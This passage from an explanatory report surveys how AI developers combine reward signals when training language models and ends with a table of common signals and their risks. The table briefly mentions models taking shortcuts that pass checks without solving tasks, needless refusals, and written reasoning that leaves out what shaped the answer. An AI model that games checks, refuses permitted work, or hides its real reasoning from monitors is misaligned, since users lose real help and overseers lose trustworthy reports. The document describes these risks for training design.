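Published recipes combine signals in several ways, but most cover only part of a model's training. *Magistral* describes Mistral's language bonus in enough detail for another team to copy it. Moonshot AI disclosed the weighted length reward it used for Kimi k1.5. OpenAI's paper on safe-completions gives the reward formula for safety-related prompts but doesn't explain how that reward combines with those for mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. Meta's 2024 mixture of judges is more complete because it assigns judges and reward models to each kind of task, but it is a research method rather than the full recipe for a released product.

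Google has disclosed less about its rewards. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data, tool-use data and "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use problem-solving and theorem-proving data. That description doesn't name the rewards, their weights or any thresholds. The October 2026 safety report covers model training in about one page out of more than 90, which leaves little room for such details. Its account of the accidental penalty is unusually informative because it reports a mistake and the measurements that revealed it.

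Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model with feedback based on written principles. Girgis and colleagues write that it can be seen as balancing several objectives, mainly helpfulness and harmlessness, but that in practice such methods usually reduce them to a single number. They also cite more recent work that uses GRPO with scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, each with a weight of 1.

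The formulas from Mistral, Moonshot, OpenAI and Meta use sums, products and conditions, and none has an adaptive multiplier. These disclosures show that a laboratory can train a useful model without one, but they are too thin to establish whether large laboratories tried multipliers and rejected them. They also don't show how the laboratories handle the signals they leave undescribed, or how many runs it took to find the published weights.

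A more useful disclosure would list each signal, whether it was maximized, constrained or left out, any threshold, and the level the finished model reached on held-out prompts. A developer could publish this without releasing training data or code. Outsiders could then see which safety requirements had a stated limit and which depended on a weight in the reward.

### Common signals and their usual treatment

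The treatments below are starting points, and a product's requirements can override any of them. Where common practice and the evidence differ, the table gives both.

| Signal | Usual treatment | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Maximize | More is better, and automatic checkers are hard to fool | Shortcuts that pass the check without solving the task |
| Helpfulness | Maximize, with a KL limit or a reward that levels off | People want more of it, but the reward model is only a stand-in | Overoptimization |
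| Harm | Fixed weight, product or condition in published recipes; a limit on the rate of violations suits serious harm better | Extra helpfulness shouldn't pay for a dangerous response | Needless refusals, and harm that the cost model misses |
| Format | Small fixed reward, a condition, or enforcement during generation | It is easy to check, and nothing is gained beyond compliance | Easy reward that distracts from the task |
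| Length | Penalty above a limit, or a budget on the average | Tokens cost time and money, but hard problems need more of them | Lost accuracy on hard problems |
| KL divergence | Fixed penalty with a learned reward; often left out with a reliable checker | Reward models are less trustworthy far from their training data | Forgetting without it, and blocked improvements if it is too strict |
| Fluency | No direct reward; protect it with a KL limit or a threshold on repetition | Very predictable text is not better text | Repetitive or incoherent responses |
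| Written reasoning | Keep judgments about its content out of the reward, and monitor it | It can reveal problems that the answer conceals | Pressure from other rewards, and reasoning that omits what influenced the answer |
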